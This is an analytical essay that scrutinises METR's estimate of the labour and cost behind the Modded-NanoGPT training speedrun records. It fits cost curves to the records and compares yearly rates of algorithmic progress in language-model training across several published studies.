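The largest omission anyone has quantified is the time one contributor spent thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. In his interview, the contributor, who has 18 records, estimated that this took about 500 hours over the year. He regarded the time as shared by all his records, so none of the figures for single records include it. METR's main text describes this work as "several days across a year", but 500 hours is more than 60 eight-hour days.

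Adding the 500 hours of background thinking raises the total by 30%, to 2,150 hours or about $320,000. That assumes no one else did any, which is unlikely. The 500 hours average 28 for each of his 18 records, slightly more than the 24 hours of direct work that the interviews suggest. If every record needed as much background thinking, the total would more than double.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
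|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimates without correction | 1,040 | $160,000 |
| Factor of 1.23 (without record 46) | 1,280 | $190,000 |
| METR's estimate (factor of 1.58) | 1,650 | $250,000 |
| METR's estimate plus 500 hours | 2,150 | $320,000 |
| Upper end of the interval (factor of 2.62) | 2,700 | $410,000 |
| METR's estimate plus 28 hours for every record | 3,900 | $590,000 |

The last row is probably too high, since this contributor was among the most committed and some of his conversations helped other people's records. Whether to count such time depends on the purpose. An estimate of what the same progress would cost an employer should include it, because the employer would be paying for his thinking as well as his coding.

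Learning is a similar case. The same contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly getting to know the code and the submission process. The judge estimates hours for an engineer who already has the relevant experience, so its estimates will leave out much of this time. If each of the 38 contributors needed even 35 hours to get started, the total would be 1,330 hours, nearly as much as METR's entire estimate. Each new contributor has to spend this time, but does not repeat it for later improvements.

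### Upstream research

Effort on upstream research, the earlier work published elsewhere that an entry draws on, is harder to estimate. Three of the six interviewed records (38, 43 and 46) drew on outside papers. METR acknowledges that the true effort behind these records would be much larger if it included the hours spent on those papers.

Studies of AI research as a whole have the same difficulty. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI describe their attempts to measure the effort behind better language models. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Including all of computer vision would overstate the effort, because most of that work has nothing to do with language models. Counting the staff and computing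 power of AI companies misses academic research.

The speedrun raises the same problem of how to divide shared effort. FlashAttention 3, the attention library behind record 29, also serves many other projects, so it would make little sense to attribute all the work of developing it to one record. Leaving out upstream work is reasonable when estimating how much effort the next 1% will take a team that can read the published literature, but it underestimates the total effort society puts into algorithmic progress.

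The curve also leaves out more of the true effort for early records than for later ones, because the early records borrowed more. It therefore exaggerates how little effort progress used to take.

The eightfold gap in labour between invented and imported changes seems to support this. The gap is based on the judge's estimates, which put an imported change at only about 2 hours per 1% gain. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, because METR gave the judge each record's classification and told it that inventions require more exploration than imports. A judge that follows these instructions will assign more hours to inventions whether or not they took longer.

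The interviews do not show the same gap. Record 38, which the judge classed as imported, took 53 hours per 1%, while record 58, an invention, took 9. Together, the three records with outside sources took 17 hours per 1%, and the other three took 13. Six records are too few to refute the eightfold figure, but they don't support it. Importing a technique probably took very little time in 2024, but by late 2025 the easy imports were gone, and making a published method work in such a highly tuned program could take days.

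### People without records, computing costs and AI help

METR notes in its April analysis that the leaderboard shows only ideas that worked. It omits failed experiments and also people who never beat the record, so the total doesn't count someone who tried for a month and failed. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup, which METR finds "somewhat reassuring" evidence against a large pool of unobserved workers. METR accepts that leaving such people out makes its estimate too low.

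The reply is weak because it shows that a few people produced most of the gains, but not how many hours others spent without success. A contest with hundreds of unsuccessful entrants could have the same concentration among its winners. The 90% also mostly reflects the early period, because about three-quarters of the total gain in log points came by record 19. The two interviewees set 30% of the records but account for only 12% of the speedup, probably because they arrived after the large early gains.

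Such concentration is common in open-source software. Robles and colleagues cite a study of the Apache project in which the 15 most productive of nearly 400 programmers wrote 88% of the code. Other research in their review found about ten non-programming participants for every programmer. An estimate based only on accepted code would also miss the time these people spend on tasks such as reporting bugs.

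Forks and pull requests give some indication of the size of the speedrun's hidden pool. In February 2025, *Modded-NanoGPT* had 241 forks, which are personal copies of a repository, usually made to change the code. An undated snapshot in SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan* shows 27 pull requests in 30 days, while the leaderboard has gained fewer than four records a month on average. Some forks are never used, and some pull requests only correct documentation or belong to another track. Still, if 200 people had each spent five hours on unsuccessful attempts, they would add 1,000 hours to the total.

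Computing costs matter less than labour. Each of the two contributors spent around $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or roughly $230 to $320 per record. By METR's figures, labour costs about $3,100 per record, so including GPUs would raise the cost by 7 to 10%. Both contributors worked mostly on a single chip and rented a full machine only for final experiments. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR leaves computing costs out of the human curve, but the resulting error is small compared with the uncertainty about hours.

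AI assistance creates an error in the opposite direction. Four records (32, 60, 69 and 72) credit an AI agent alongside a person, and the teams have not disclosed how much of the work the person did. The judge still estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. At the average number of hours per record, these four contribute about 80 hours, or 5% of the total, but people did not work all of those hours. Other entrants who used AI coding assistants may also have spent less time than the judge assumed. The total therefore combines estimates of the hours people worked with estimates of the hours they would have needed without AI.

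### Cheaper substitutes for hours

The simplest way to measure effort is to count records and assume that each took the same amount of work. Using a flat 13 hours per record gives almost the same curve as using the judge's uncertain estimates. METR found essentially no correlation between those estimates and either the size of the gain or the order of the records. Random differences of about 8 hours per record largely cancel out over sixty records, leaving an error of around 8% in the total.

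The judge's main contribution is thus evidence that the work per record has stayed roughly constant, but this is what the judge is least able to assess. If one idea in five worked in 2024 and only one in thirty did by 2026, neither the number of records nor the code of the successful entries would reveal the change. The contributors' impression that records did not become quicker or slower to find is more direct evidence, but it comes from two people. The number of records also depends on how entrants package their work, since one person may submit six changes together and another may submit them one at a time.

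Lines of code are another common proxy for effort, and several of the models that Robles and colleagues review use them. Line counts measure the size of the result, which has little to do with effort in this contest. Record 43 took five hours and changed one line, and record 46 took 40 hours and produced a fairly small patch. For record 12, the repository contains the code for switching to a new attention library, but writing the library took much more effort and was done elsewhere.

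Users of the code-hosting site GitHub give stars to repositories they like, so star counts measure attention. Modded-NanoGPT had 2,272 stars in February 2025. Unlike records or code, stars could in principle reflect interest from people who tried and failed. But giving a star takes a second, and a popular post about Muon could bring in hundreds without any additional work on the speedrun.

Measuring effort by calendar time assumes that the same number of people work equally hard every month, and the interviews contradict this. One contributor was active for only three or four months, and record 58 came from a burst of work over a holiday. For the gap between records in early 2025, calendar time gives four months of effort and a count of records or lines of code gives none, and both estimates are probably wrong.

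## Fitting the curve and reading its slope

METR's cost curve rises steeply over the first $50,000 or so of labour, then much less steeply. The elbow comes around record 19, in January 2025. Before it, each 1% improvement cost around $200. After it, each 1% took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. Both slopes are easy to reproduce, but it is harder to tell which mathematical curve they belong to, and the cost of future improvements depends on which curve is right.

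### Two slopes and an elbow

Record 19 took 3.142 minutes, against 45 minutes for the baseline. The steep part of the curve therefore gives:

gain = ln(45 / 3.142) = 2.66, or 266 log points

cost per log point = $50,000 / 266 = $188

For the later part, as before, $200,000 of labour for 84 log points gives about $2,400 each, or 15.7 hours.

The match in the steep part of the curve confirms that METR's 1% is a log point there too. It isn't evidence that the hours are accurate, because METR calculated its slopes from the same hours.

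Each log point took about 13 times as much labour after the elbow, almost entirely because records brought smaller gains. The average gain per record fell from 14.8 log points to 1.3, while the estimated labour per record rose only from about 18.5 hours to 21.

Dividing the history into shorter periods shows a more gradual bend than fitting two straight lines does. The table below assigns every record the same cost of $3,080, METR's average after correcting for underestimated hours. The times up to record 41 come from *Modded-NanoGPT*, and the last time, 81.8 seconds, is djdumpling's figure for the record standing in May 2026. The third row accounts for the changes in timing after record 21.

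| Records | Gain (log points) | Gain per record | Cost per log point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 219 | 19.9 | $155 |
| 12 to 19 | 47 | 6.7 | $460 |
| 19 to 41 | 32 | 1.5 | $2,100 |
| 41 to 82 | 54 | 1.3 | $2,300 |

The cost triples after record 12 and more than quadruples after record 19. The later line would average about $1,600 per log point if it started at record 12 and $2,300 if it started at record 25, so METR's figure depends little on the exact starting point as long as the line excludes the early records.

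Uncounted upstream research may explain more of the elbow than any change in difficulty does, since the early records borrowed the most from earlier work. At the later price of $2,400 per log point, the first 266 log points would have cost about $640,000, or $590,000 more than METR's estimate. That difference would pay for roughly 3,900 hours of work, or two years for one person.

METR noted in April that the early imports included rotary embeddings, a new activation function and the FlexAttention library. Developing these very probably took more than two person-years. Counting all of that work would remove the elbow in the curve, and might make early gains look more expensive than later ones. Counting only a small share, because the techniques also serve thousands of other projects, would leave some of the elbow. The $200 is best read as the cost of adding existing ideas to an old program.

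### Candidate curves

The simplest curve assumes that every log point costs the same. If E is cumulative effort in dollars, then:

ln A = cE + constant

At $2,400 per log point, halving the training time costs 69 × $2,400, or about $166,000, however fast the program already is. This constant cost would make sense if people found new ideas as quickly as they used up old ones.

A power law assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by the same factor:

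A = kE^r

Here r is the returns parameter, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort, E, doubles. If r is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies efficiency by 1.41. The next log point of efficiency (a gain of about 1%) requires 0.01 × E/r of additional effort, which grows in proportion to E. With r at 0.5, that log point costs $5,000 after $250,000 of work and $10,000 after $500,000.

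METR treats its straight line as a local approximation and thinks a curve over a wider range is likely to be a power law. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) provide some precedent in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, where they found that improvements in speedrunning world records follow a power-law pattern. Their model forecast new records better than assuming no improvement, and it also worked on machine-learning benchmarks. But a pattern in the sizes of record improvements doesn't establish how records relate to hours of work.

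Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. METR uses this version:

(1/A) × dA/dt = R × A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, and R is research effort per unit of time. The difficulty exponent, β, determines how much harder proportional gains become as efficiency rises. If β is 1, the next log point takes twice as much research effort once the program is twice as fast.

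Time drops out of the equation when we measure effort cumulatively. In suitable units, the effort spent in a short interval is dE = R dt, so:

A^(β−1) dA = dE

Integrating from A = 1 at E = 0 gives:

A^β = 1 + βE, or A = (1 + βE)^(1/β)

When βE is much larger than 1, this is approximately A = (βE)^(1/β), a power law with r = 1/β. As β approaches zero, the full expression approaches e^E, so ln A becomes a straight line in E. The constant-cost line and the power law are both special cases of the Jones equation, and estimating β is a way to choose between them.

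*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a more general form in which the research input has an exponent λ, so that r = λ/β. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The paper cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

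METR's version sets λ to 1, and any curve plotted against cumulative hours needs that assumption. Otherwise, a hundred hours from ten people in one week would bring less progress than a hundred hours from one person over ten weeks, and the total alone would not determine efficiency. If entrants got in each other's way, a log point of progress in the busy autumn of 2025 took more hours than it would have in one of the speedrun's quieter periods, even if the ideas were no harder to find.

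None of these curves has a floor, but training cannot take zero seconds. Suppose that some minimum time, T_min, always remains and that effort shrinks only the rest:

T = T_min + (T₀ − T_min) × e^(−cE)

With a floor of T_min, the hours needed per log point rise by a factor of T/(T − T_min). A floor of 10 seconds would have raised them by only 8% between record 19 and April 2026, too little to detect with such rough estimates of hours. A floor of 40 seconds would have raised them by 54%.

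In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach expects the speedrun to reach a limit eventually, as other tightly constrained contests do. But he thinks training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient first, especially if larger changes to the architecture are allowed. He also warns that fixed tasks, such as preparing the chips' code and loading data, may take up a larger share of the time as runs get shorter. Preparing the code matters less than he suggests, because *Modded-NanoGPT* has left it untimed since early 2025, but data loading still counts toward the time.

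Record 41 offers a simple test of the straight line against a power law. Suppose both curves pass through records 19 and 82, and every record took the same labour. The power law, with effort counted from the start of the contest, then predicts a gain of 46 log points between records 19 and 41, while the straight line predicts 30. The actual gain was 32, so the straight line clearly fits better, provided that later records took no more work than earlier ones.

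### Is the difficulty exponent close to zero?

METR estimates β from the later part of the curve, where training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, a doubling of efficiency. Over that range, each 1% gain took about the same effort, and the two contributors also told METR that improvements had not become slower to find. Under the equation, doubling efficiency multiplies the effort needed per log point by 2^β. Since that effort stayed about the same, 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0.

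This estimate is sensitive to small errors in cost because it covers only a single doubling. β would be 0.26 if the true cost rose by 20%, and 0.58 if it rose by 50%.

The leaderboard itself gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, although METR did not make this calculation. With equal labour per record, the cost per log point was 10% higher in records 41 to 82 than in records 19 to 41. The midpoints of those two periods are 43 log points apart, so:

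β = ln(1.10) / 0.43 ≈ 0.2

Leaving out the correction for the new timing rules would bring this down to almost exactly zero. The correction is only 2.7 log points.

Random variation matters more. Between records 19 and 41, the gains had a standard deviation of 1.2 log points around a mean of 1.5, and the LLM judge's estimates varied by 8 hours around a mean of 13. If later records vary independently and in the same proportions, the standard error of β is about 0.6. The range within two standard errors of the estimate, about −1 to 1.5, includes both constant effort per unit of gain and effort per unit of gain that doubles with every doubling of speed.

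This range also includes values that fit other evidence better. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses an r of about 1.25 for software, which implies a β of 0.8 if λ is 1. The speedrun gives little reason to prefer a β of zero over one of 0.8.

METR calls the stability somewhat surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The full history appears to support that doubt. A Jones curve that passes through the baseline, the elbow and April 2026 has a β of about 1.9, or an r of about 0.5. On that curve, a log point cost $960 at the elbow and $4,800 in April 2026.

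But the same curve implies that the first log point cost about $6, or two minutes of labour, which is implausible even for copying a known technique. No single β fits the whole history well. The better explanation is that the early records used up a stock of imported techniques and the later ones depended on slower work, so a β near 0 can describe only the later process.

Even there, β is a net figure. Erdil and colleagues warn that a measure of research effort may miss other influences on progress, such as better equipment or discoveries in neighbouring fields. During the speedrun, contributors built better tools for running experiments, AI coding assistants improved, outside researchers kept publishing methods to borrow, and each test run got shorter as the record fell. If these changes made an hour of work more productive, the effort needed for a gain could stay level even as good ideas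 became scarcer.

The Yale students' entry of May 2026 suggests another way the effort required could stay level. djdumpling describes the existing program as close to the best possible in nearly every direction they tried. In one experiment, they let the model learn how sharply each attention head (a unit that selects which earlier tokens to use) should focus. Within 200 steps, training had returned every head to roughly the existing setting.

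Their successful change added a step that removes from each head's output the part that repeats information the model already has about the current token. The amount removed is learned in training, and in an early version it ranged from 8% to 96% across heads. djdumpling's explanation is that a replacement must beat a component that people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. Gains could therefore become harder to find within each part of the program while new kinds of addition keep the average effort per gain steady. But the students found only one such addition in dozens of experiments, so their case is little evidence of how often new ones turn up.

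### Elasticity depends on where counting starts

Economists often summarise a curve like this by its elasticity, the percentage gain in efficiency for each 1% increase in cumulative effort. It equals E multiplied by the slope of ln A. METR does not report an elasticity, but a simple calculation from its figures gives one. At $2,500 per log point, the slope is 0.01/2,500, or 0.000004 per dollar:

just after the elbow: 50,000 × 0.000004 = 0.2

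in April 2026: 250,000 × 0.000004 = 1.0

Between the elbow and April 2026, the elasticity rises fivefold while the cost of a log point stays constant, because another 1% of effort grows from $500 of work to $2,500. Just before the elbow, where a log point cost $200, the elasticity was 2.5.

A power law has the same elasticity everywhere, and that elasticity is r. The elasticity of a straight cost curve varies, so neither 0.2 nor 1.0 is an estimate of long-run r. With β at exactly zero, the elasticity would keep rising without limit. Erdil and colleagues describe a naive estimate of r that divides the growth of output by the growth of input. Between the elbow and April 2026, efficiency grew by 84 log points and cumulative effort by 161 (a factor of five), which gives 0.52. This is only an average over a range in which the local elasticity rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

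Counting upstream research changes the result much more. Suppose that it took place before the speedrun began. It then adds a fixed amount to E and leaves the later slope unchanged:

| Effort counted | Elasticity just after the elbow | Elasticity in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only work since record 19 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All work on the speedrun | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The same plus $250,000 upstream | 1.2 | 2.0 |
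| The same plus $1 million upstream | 4.2 | 5.0 |

All four rows describe the same records and the same later effort per log point. An r calculated from the speedrun therefore means little unless the analyst also states where the counting starts. It is especially risky to compare it with an r from a field where researchers counted decades of earlier work.

Upstream research has also continued during the contest. If this doubled the true cost of each later log point to $5,000, the slope would halve. With $1 million of earlier research, the elasticity in April 2026 would then be 2.9 rather than 5.0.

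Errors in the wage or in the correction to the judge's hours change the dollar price but not the elasticity, because they scale past effort and the cost of the next log point by the same factor. They don't affect β either. β also doesn't depend on where counting starts, because it compares the price of a gain at two levels of efficiency. It is the safer number to estimate from a leaderboard, although the data here are too noisy to estimate it well.

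Studies of innovation often face the problem of deciding whose work to count. In computer chess, for example, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people working on the best engines or everyone working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a young field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, which lowers the estimate of r. They also quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not decide which research to count.

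### The cost curve without the hours

METR found almost no correlation between the judge's hour estimates and the records' speedups or order. The R², or share of variation that a fitted line explains, is 0.00 for speedup and 0.01 for record order. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that the judge did not simply infer hours from the size of the improvement. The estimates also vary a good deal between records, so the steady average doesn't come from the judge giving nearly the same answer every time.

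Unfortunately, this also means that the cost curve is approximately a plot of log speedup against the number of records, with the horizontal axis relabelled in dollars.

The average gain per record has stayed near 1.3 log points, which anyone can check on the leaderboard. Returns are stable only if the work per record has also stayed level, and METR itself calls the conclusion it drew from the judge very weak.

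Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least improve the model's fit compared with assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). They found that measures often fail this test in practice. The judge's hours also fail it on individual records, since knowing the hours does not help predict the gain.

Effort may still matter. Random errors in the hours pull the fitted slope towards zero, which can hide a real relationship. For the six records covered by METR's interviews, the hours contributors reported have a correlation of about 0.5 with the gain. Six points are too few to establish anything, but the result is consistent with a real effect that the judge's errors obscure. METR also finds weak trends in the expected direction within each group of imported, adapted and invented changes. These trends disappear when the groups are combined, because imports tend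 to take little work and bring large gains, while inventions tend to do the reverse.

One online commenter used record number instead of hours of work, and fitted the logarithm of training time against the logarithm of record number. The slope was −0.80 before a break at record 12 and −0.53 after it. If every record takes the same work, these slopes correspond to r values of 0.80 and 0.53, which would mean diminishing returns.

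This is weak evidence. The commenter posted a summary written by an AI system, and joining the end points of each phase gives steeper slopes of about −0.88 and −0.68. The leaderboard times also don't fit the summary's description of the later phase as a steady power law, since the slope was about −0.38 between records 20 and 41 and −0.78 between records 41 and 82. A constant percentage gain per record produces this kind of steepening on logarithmic axes.

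### Why running totals look smooth

METR calls the average slope after the elbow "remarkably stable" over any significant period. Some of that stability arises because both axes of a cost curve are running totals, one of log gains and the other of hours, and two totals of positive numbers always rise together. Individual gains between records 19 and 41 ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 log points. Over 63 records, random variation of this size would typically move the total by only about 10 log points, or 11%.

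Epidemiologists have studied the resulting overconfidence. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and estimated how infectious the disease was, separately from weekly and cumulative cases. The cumulative estimates were fairly accurate on average, but their 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

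The usual fitting methods assume independent errors, but each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones, so an unusual week affects every later point. The fit still treats each point as new evidence, and the smoothness of the series makes the noise look smaller than it is. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reports the same pattern, with the typical confidence interval about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts.

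METR avoids the worst form of this error because it repeatedly calls its slope uncertain and does not attach a narrow interval to it. The same caution applies to anyone who judges by eye how straight the curve is. King and colleagues recommend fitting the separate observations instead. For the speedrun, that means comparing each record's gain with the hours spent on that record, which gave an R² of 0.00.

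Cumulative effort can also be hard to distinguish from the passage of time, which weakens it as an explanation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, while Moore's law relates it to the date. Cumulative production usually grows exponentially and fairly smoothly, so the two rules make similar predictions. Distinguishing them requires data in which production growth fluctuates a lot.

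The speedrun's uneven history should in principle be ideal for testing whether the return to effort is steady, since months of hard work without a record would be evidence against it. But METR's total includes no effort for the gap in early 2025, even if people were working then.

### Failed attempts and the shape of the curve

If the share of failed work missing from the total stays constant, the true curve is the measured one stretched sideways, and β doesn't change. If failures become more common as the program improves, the measured curve stays straight even though the true one bends.

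The students' project gives an idea of how much work can disappear in this way. They worked across about two dozen versions of the code, and djdumpling reports that they rejected about a third of their ideas after a single training run. They tested most of the others with eight runs each, because the loss varies by about 0.0014 between runs, which makes smaller improvements hard to detect. The finished entry changed about 15 lines. Nobody has comparable counts of rejected ideas for the 2024 records.

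The contest's rules may also keep the gain per record artificially steady. An improvement too small to distinguish from noise can't earn a record, but an entrant can combine it with others until the total is large enough. As individual improvements get smaller, each record might then contain more of them and take more hours, while the average gain stays near 1.3 log points. The smallest gains on the leaderboard are well below that average, so the noise threshold probably doesn't explain all of the stability.

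A modest drift in the hours per record would change the shape of the curve. If records 20 to 41 had taken 12.5 hours each and records 42 to 82 had taken 25, instead of about 20.5 throughout, the total would be the same, but the power law that missed record 41 by 14 log points would pass through it.

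## What the records imply about past yearly progress

Multiplying a cost curve's slope by the hours people worked in a year gives a yearly rate of progress. A gain of L log points multiplies efficiency by e^(L/100). On the speedrun, efficiency rose about 6.5-fold a year from May 2024 to March 2026, but only about twofold a year after January 2025. Nobody has published these rates, but they can be calculated from the record times and dates. The hours in the table below come from METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), the July note that contains the cost curve, with dollars converted back to hours at $150 an hour.

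| Period | Hours worked per year | Hours per log point | Log points per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records 1 to 19 (May 2024 to January 2025) | 530 | 1.3 | 420 | 70 |
| Records 19 to 82 (January 2025 to April 2026) | 1,070 | 16 | 67 | 2.0 |
| Records 1 to 82 | 860 | 4.7 | 180 | 6.2 |

The rate of 6.5 comes from the fall from 45 minutes on 28 May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. It is 7.1 if the period ends on 1 March and 6.5 if it ends on 31 March. Extending the period to record 82 in April lowers the rate to 6.2, as in the table, because recent progress has been slower than the average.

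People worked about twice as many hours per year after January 2025 as before, but each log point took about 13 times as long. The 70-fold rate lasted less than eight months and came mostly from adding techniques that others had already published, so it is weak evidence of how fast research can advance.

Errors in the hours do not affect the yearly rates. If people worked twice as long as METR estimates, the hours per year would double, the log points per hour would halve, and their product, the yearly rate, would stay the same. The hours are still useful for showing how little labour these gains took. The total of 1,650 hours is less than one person-year at 2,000 hours a year. Even the highest total in the earlier table of assumptions, 3,900 hours, is about two person-years.

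The split also helps explain why progress sped up in late 2025. Efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year between records 19 and 41, and about threefold a year between record 41, in October 2025, and record 82. If every record took the same labour, the cost per log point barely changed, going from $2,100 to $2,300, but the number of records rose from about 29 a year to about 82. On these assumptions, the speedrun accelerated because people put in more work, not because ideas became easier to find.

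The slope describes what roughly half a full-time researcher achieved per year on one small program, so applying it to a much larger workforce would be a mistake. Ten people working full time would put in 20,000 hours a year, which at 16 hours per log point would make training about 270,000 times as fast and cut the 81-second run to 0.3 milliseconds.

### The same gain over two years or seven

Gundlach's analysis of the same contest gives a much lower rate, about 1.6-fold a year for training at the scale of GPT-2. His total is almost the same. He takes the roughly 30-fold fall in operations and spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, whereas the contest's own dates cover 22 months:

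30^(1/7) ≈ 1.6 a year

31^(1/1.83) ≈ 6.5 a year

The longer period is reasonable because many early records came from adding techniques published since 2019. The higher rate measures how fast entrants caught up with those techniques and then went beyond them. The lower rate is closer to how fast the whole field improved, because it includes the years other people spent on the research.

The seven-year rate has its own problem, because it spreads the gains from 2025 inventions, and from a good deal of tuning to one target, over years before the contest existed. flukeskywalker's plain baseline, built from parts that were standard by 2025, reached the target 4.4 times as fast as the original run, which is only about 1.3-fold a year over six years. Steven Byrnes reaches a similar figure by a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that improvements to the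 core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer design itself, have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

Adding Muon to the plain baseline brings its gain to 7.4-fold, still within Byrnes's limit. The speedrun's total gain is 31-fold. The remaining factor of about four comes from tuning, faster code and less standard components, and its value outside the contest is the most doubtful.

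METR cites a second analysis of GPT-2, by Parker Whitfill. Both Whitfill and Gundlach find that the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, but their totals differ widely. Whitfill estimates that training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since 2019, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost.

Most of the disagreement is about faster execution. A factor of 1.65 a year compounds to 33 over seven years. Dividing each total by 33 leaves about 21 for Whitfill and 2.3 for Gundlach. The 2.3 is close to the 2.25 that Gundlach attributes to software improvements before the speedrun began. Whitfill counts the move to 16-bit numbers and the FlashAttention library among the gains.

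Both figures could be roughly right if they measure different things. Software from 2019 would waste most of the capacity of today's chips because it was written for older ones. Gundlach starts from what OpenAI spent in 2019, so he asks how well people used the machines they had. Byrnes's guesses are also consistent with both figures. He thinks optimising code for a fixed machine could make a careless early version 20 times as fast, but a version people had already worked on for months only about three times as fast.

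METR's July note describes a fall of "around 700X" as a reduction in the compute needed to train a GPT-2-level model. The April description of it as a gain in time makes more sense, because a 700-fold fall in operations would mean a fall of about 2.6-fold a year, which contradicts the 1.6 to 1.7 that both analysts found.

| Estimate for GPT-2-scale training | Period | Total gain | Gain per year | What the total includes |
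|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, by its own dates | 2024–2026 | 31 | 6.5 | Fewer operations and faster execution |
| Gundlach, operations | 2019–2026 | about 30 | 1.6 | Fewer operations only |
| Gundlach, cost | 2019–2026 | 75 | 1.9 | Also faster execution since 2019 |
| Whitfill, time | 2019–2026 | 707 | 2.6 | The same, on fixed hardware |
| Karpathy, cost | 2019–2026 | 600 | 2.5 | Also cheaper hardware and better data |

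Karpathy's 600-fold fall in cost, in the passage that Willison quotes, looks close to Whitfill's total, but this is a coincidence. Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster execution) × 8 (better data) = 600

He offers this split as a plausibility check, not a measurement. The gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, excluding hardware, and 12.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, excluding both hardware and data. That last figure covers roughly what the speedrun measures and is less than half of the speedrun's total.

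### Rates estimated from published models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress compare models that different groups published in different years, without using a contest or any measure of effort. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example by Hernandez and Brown from 2020. The number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Like the speedrun, this method fixes a level of performance and looks for the most efficient way to reach it. It counts only operations, so faster chips and faster code don't affect the result.

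Language models took longer to analyse in this way because few groups trained to the same target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to fit a formula relating a model's performance to its size, training data and year. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from about 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

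The formula assumes that every group had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill objected that the groups with the most computation may also have had the best methods, in which case the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this might cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten. Even then, efficiency would have roughly doubled every year.

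Later estimates use scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning instead of prediction loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability number, C, for each model. They then related it to training computation, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a model can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so:

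e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The result depends heavily on k because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give a rate of 4, the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20, and the range across all three families is 1 to 50. Each family contributes only four models. The researchers are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher, who found that the least computation any model needed to reach each level of capability fell by a median factor of 16 a year.

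This approach can give badly wrong estimates when it uses few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training computation. Compounding that fivefold reduction over twelve months would imply progress of more than 200-million-fold a year. The difference came from the two companies' choices rather than from a discovery made that month.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What stays fixed |
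|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7 | | Accuracy on images |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 | Prediction loss on text |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 | Capability |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | Combined test score |
| Scher, 2025 (median) | 16 | | Combined test score |
| Epoch AI, 2026 (best guess) | 10 | 2–50 | Capability |

The ranges overlap so much that the central figures could all be compatible. Still, there is good reason to expect higher rates from test scores than from the speedrun, because estimates based on test scores count better training text as progress, while speedrun entrants must all use the same text. Developers can also choose text that resembles the tests, or train a model directly for the skills the tests require.

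Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make the training computation look even smaller. DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. Counting only the small model's training leaves out the computation that went into the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their main estimate, but developers often do not say how they made their data.

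Some of the recent gain also comes from training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that on some tests, early reasoning models brought a benefit equivalent to roughly a tenfold reduction in training compute. These models also use more compute for each answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out. The speedrun has no equivalent gain, because it is scored by loss on ordinary text.

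### Data or methods

The higher rates are hard to attribute to better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are fairly similar. Anson Ho finds this implausible and thinks data quality explains much of the difference.

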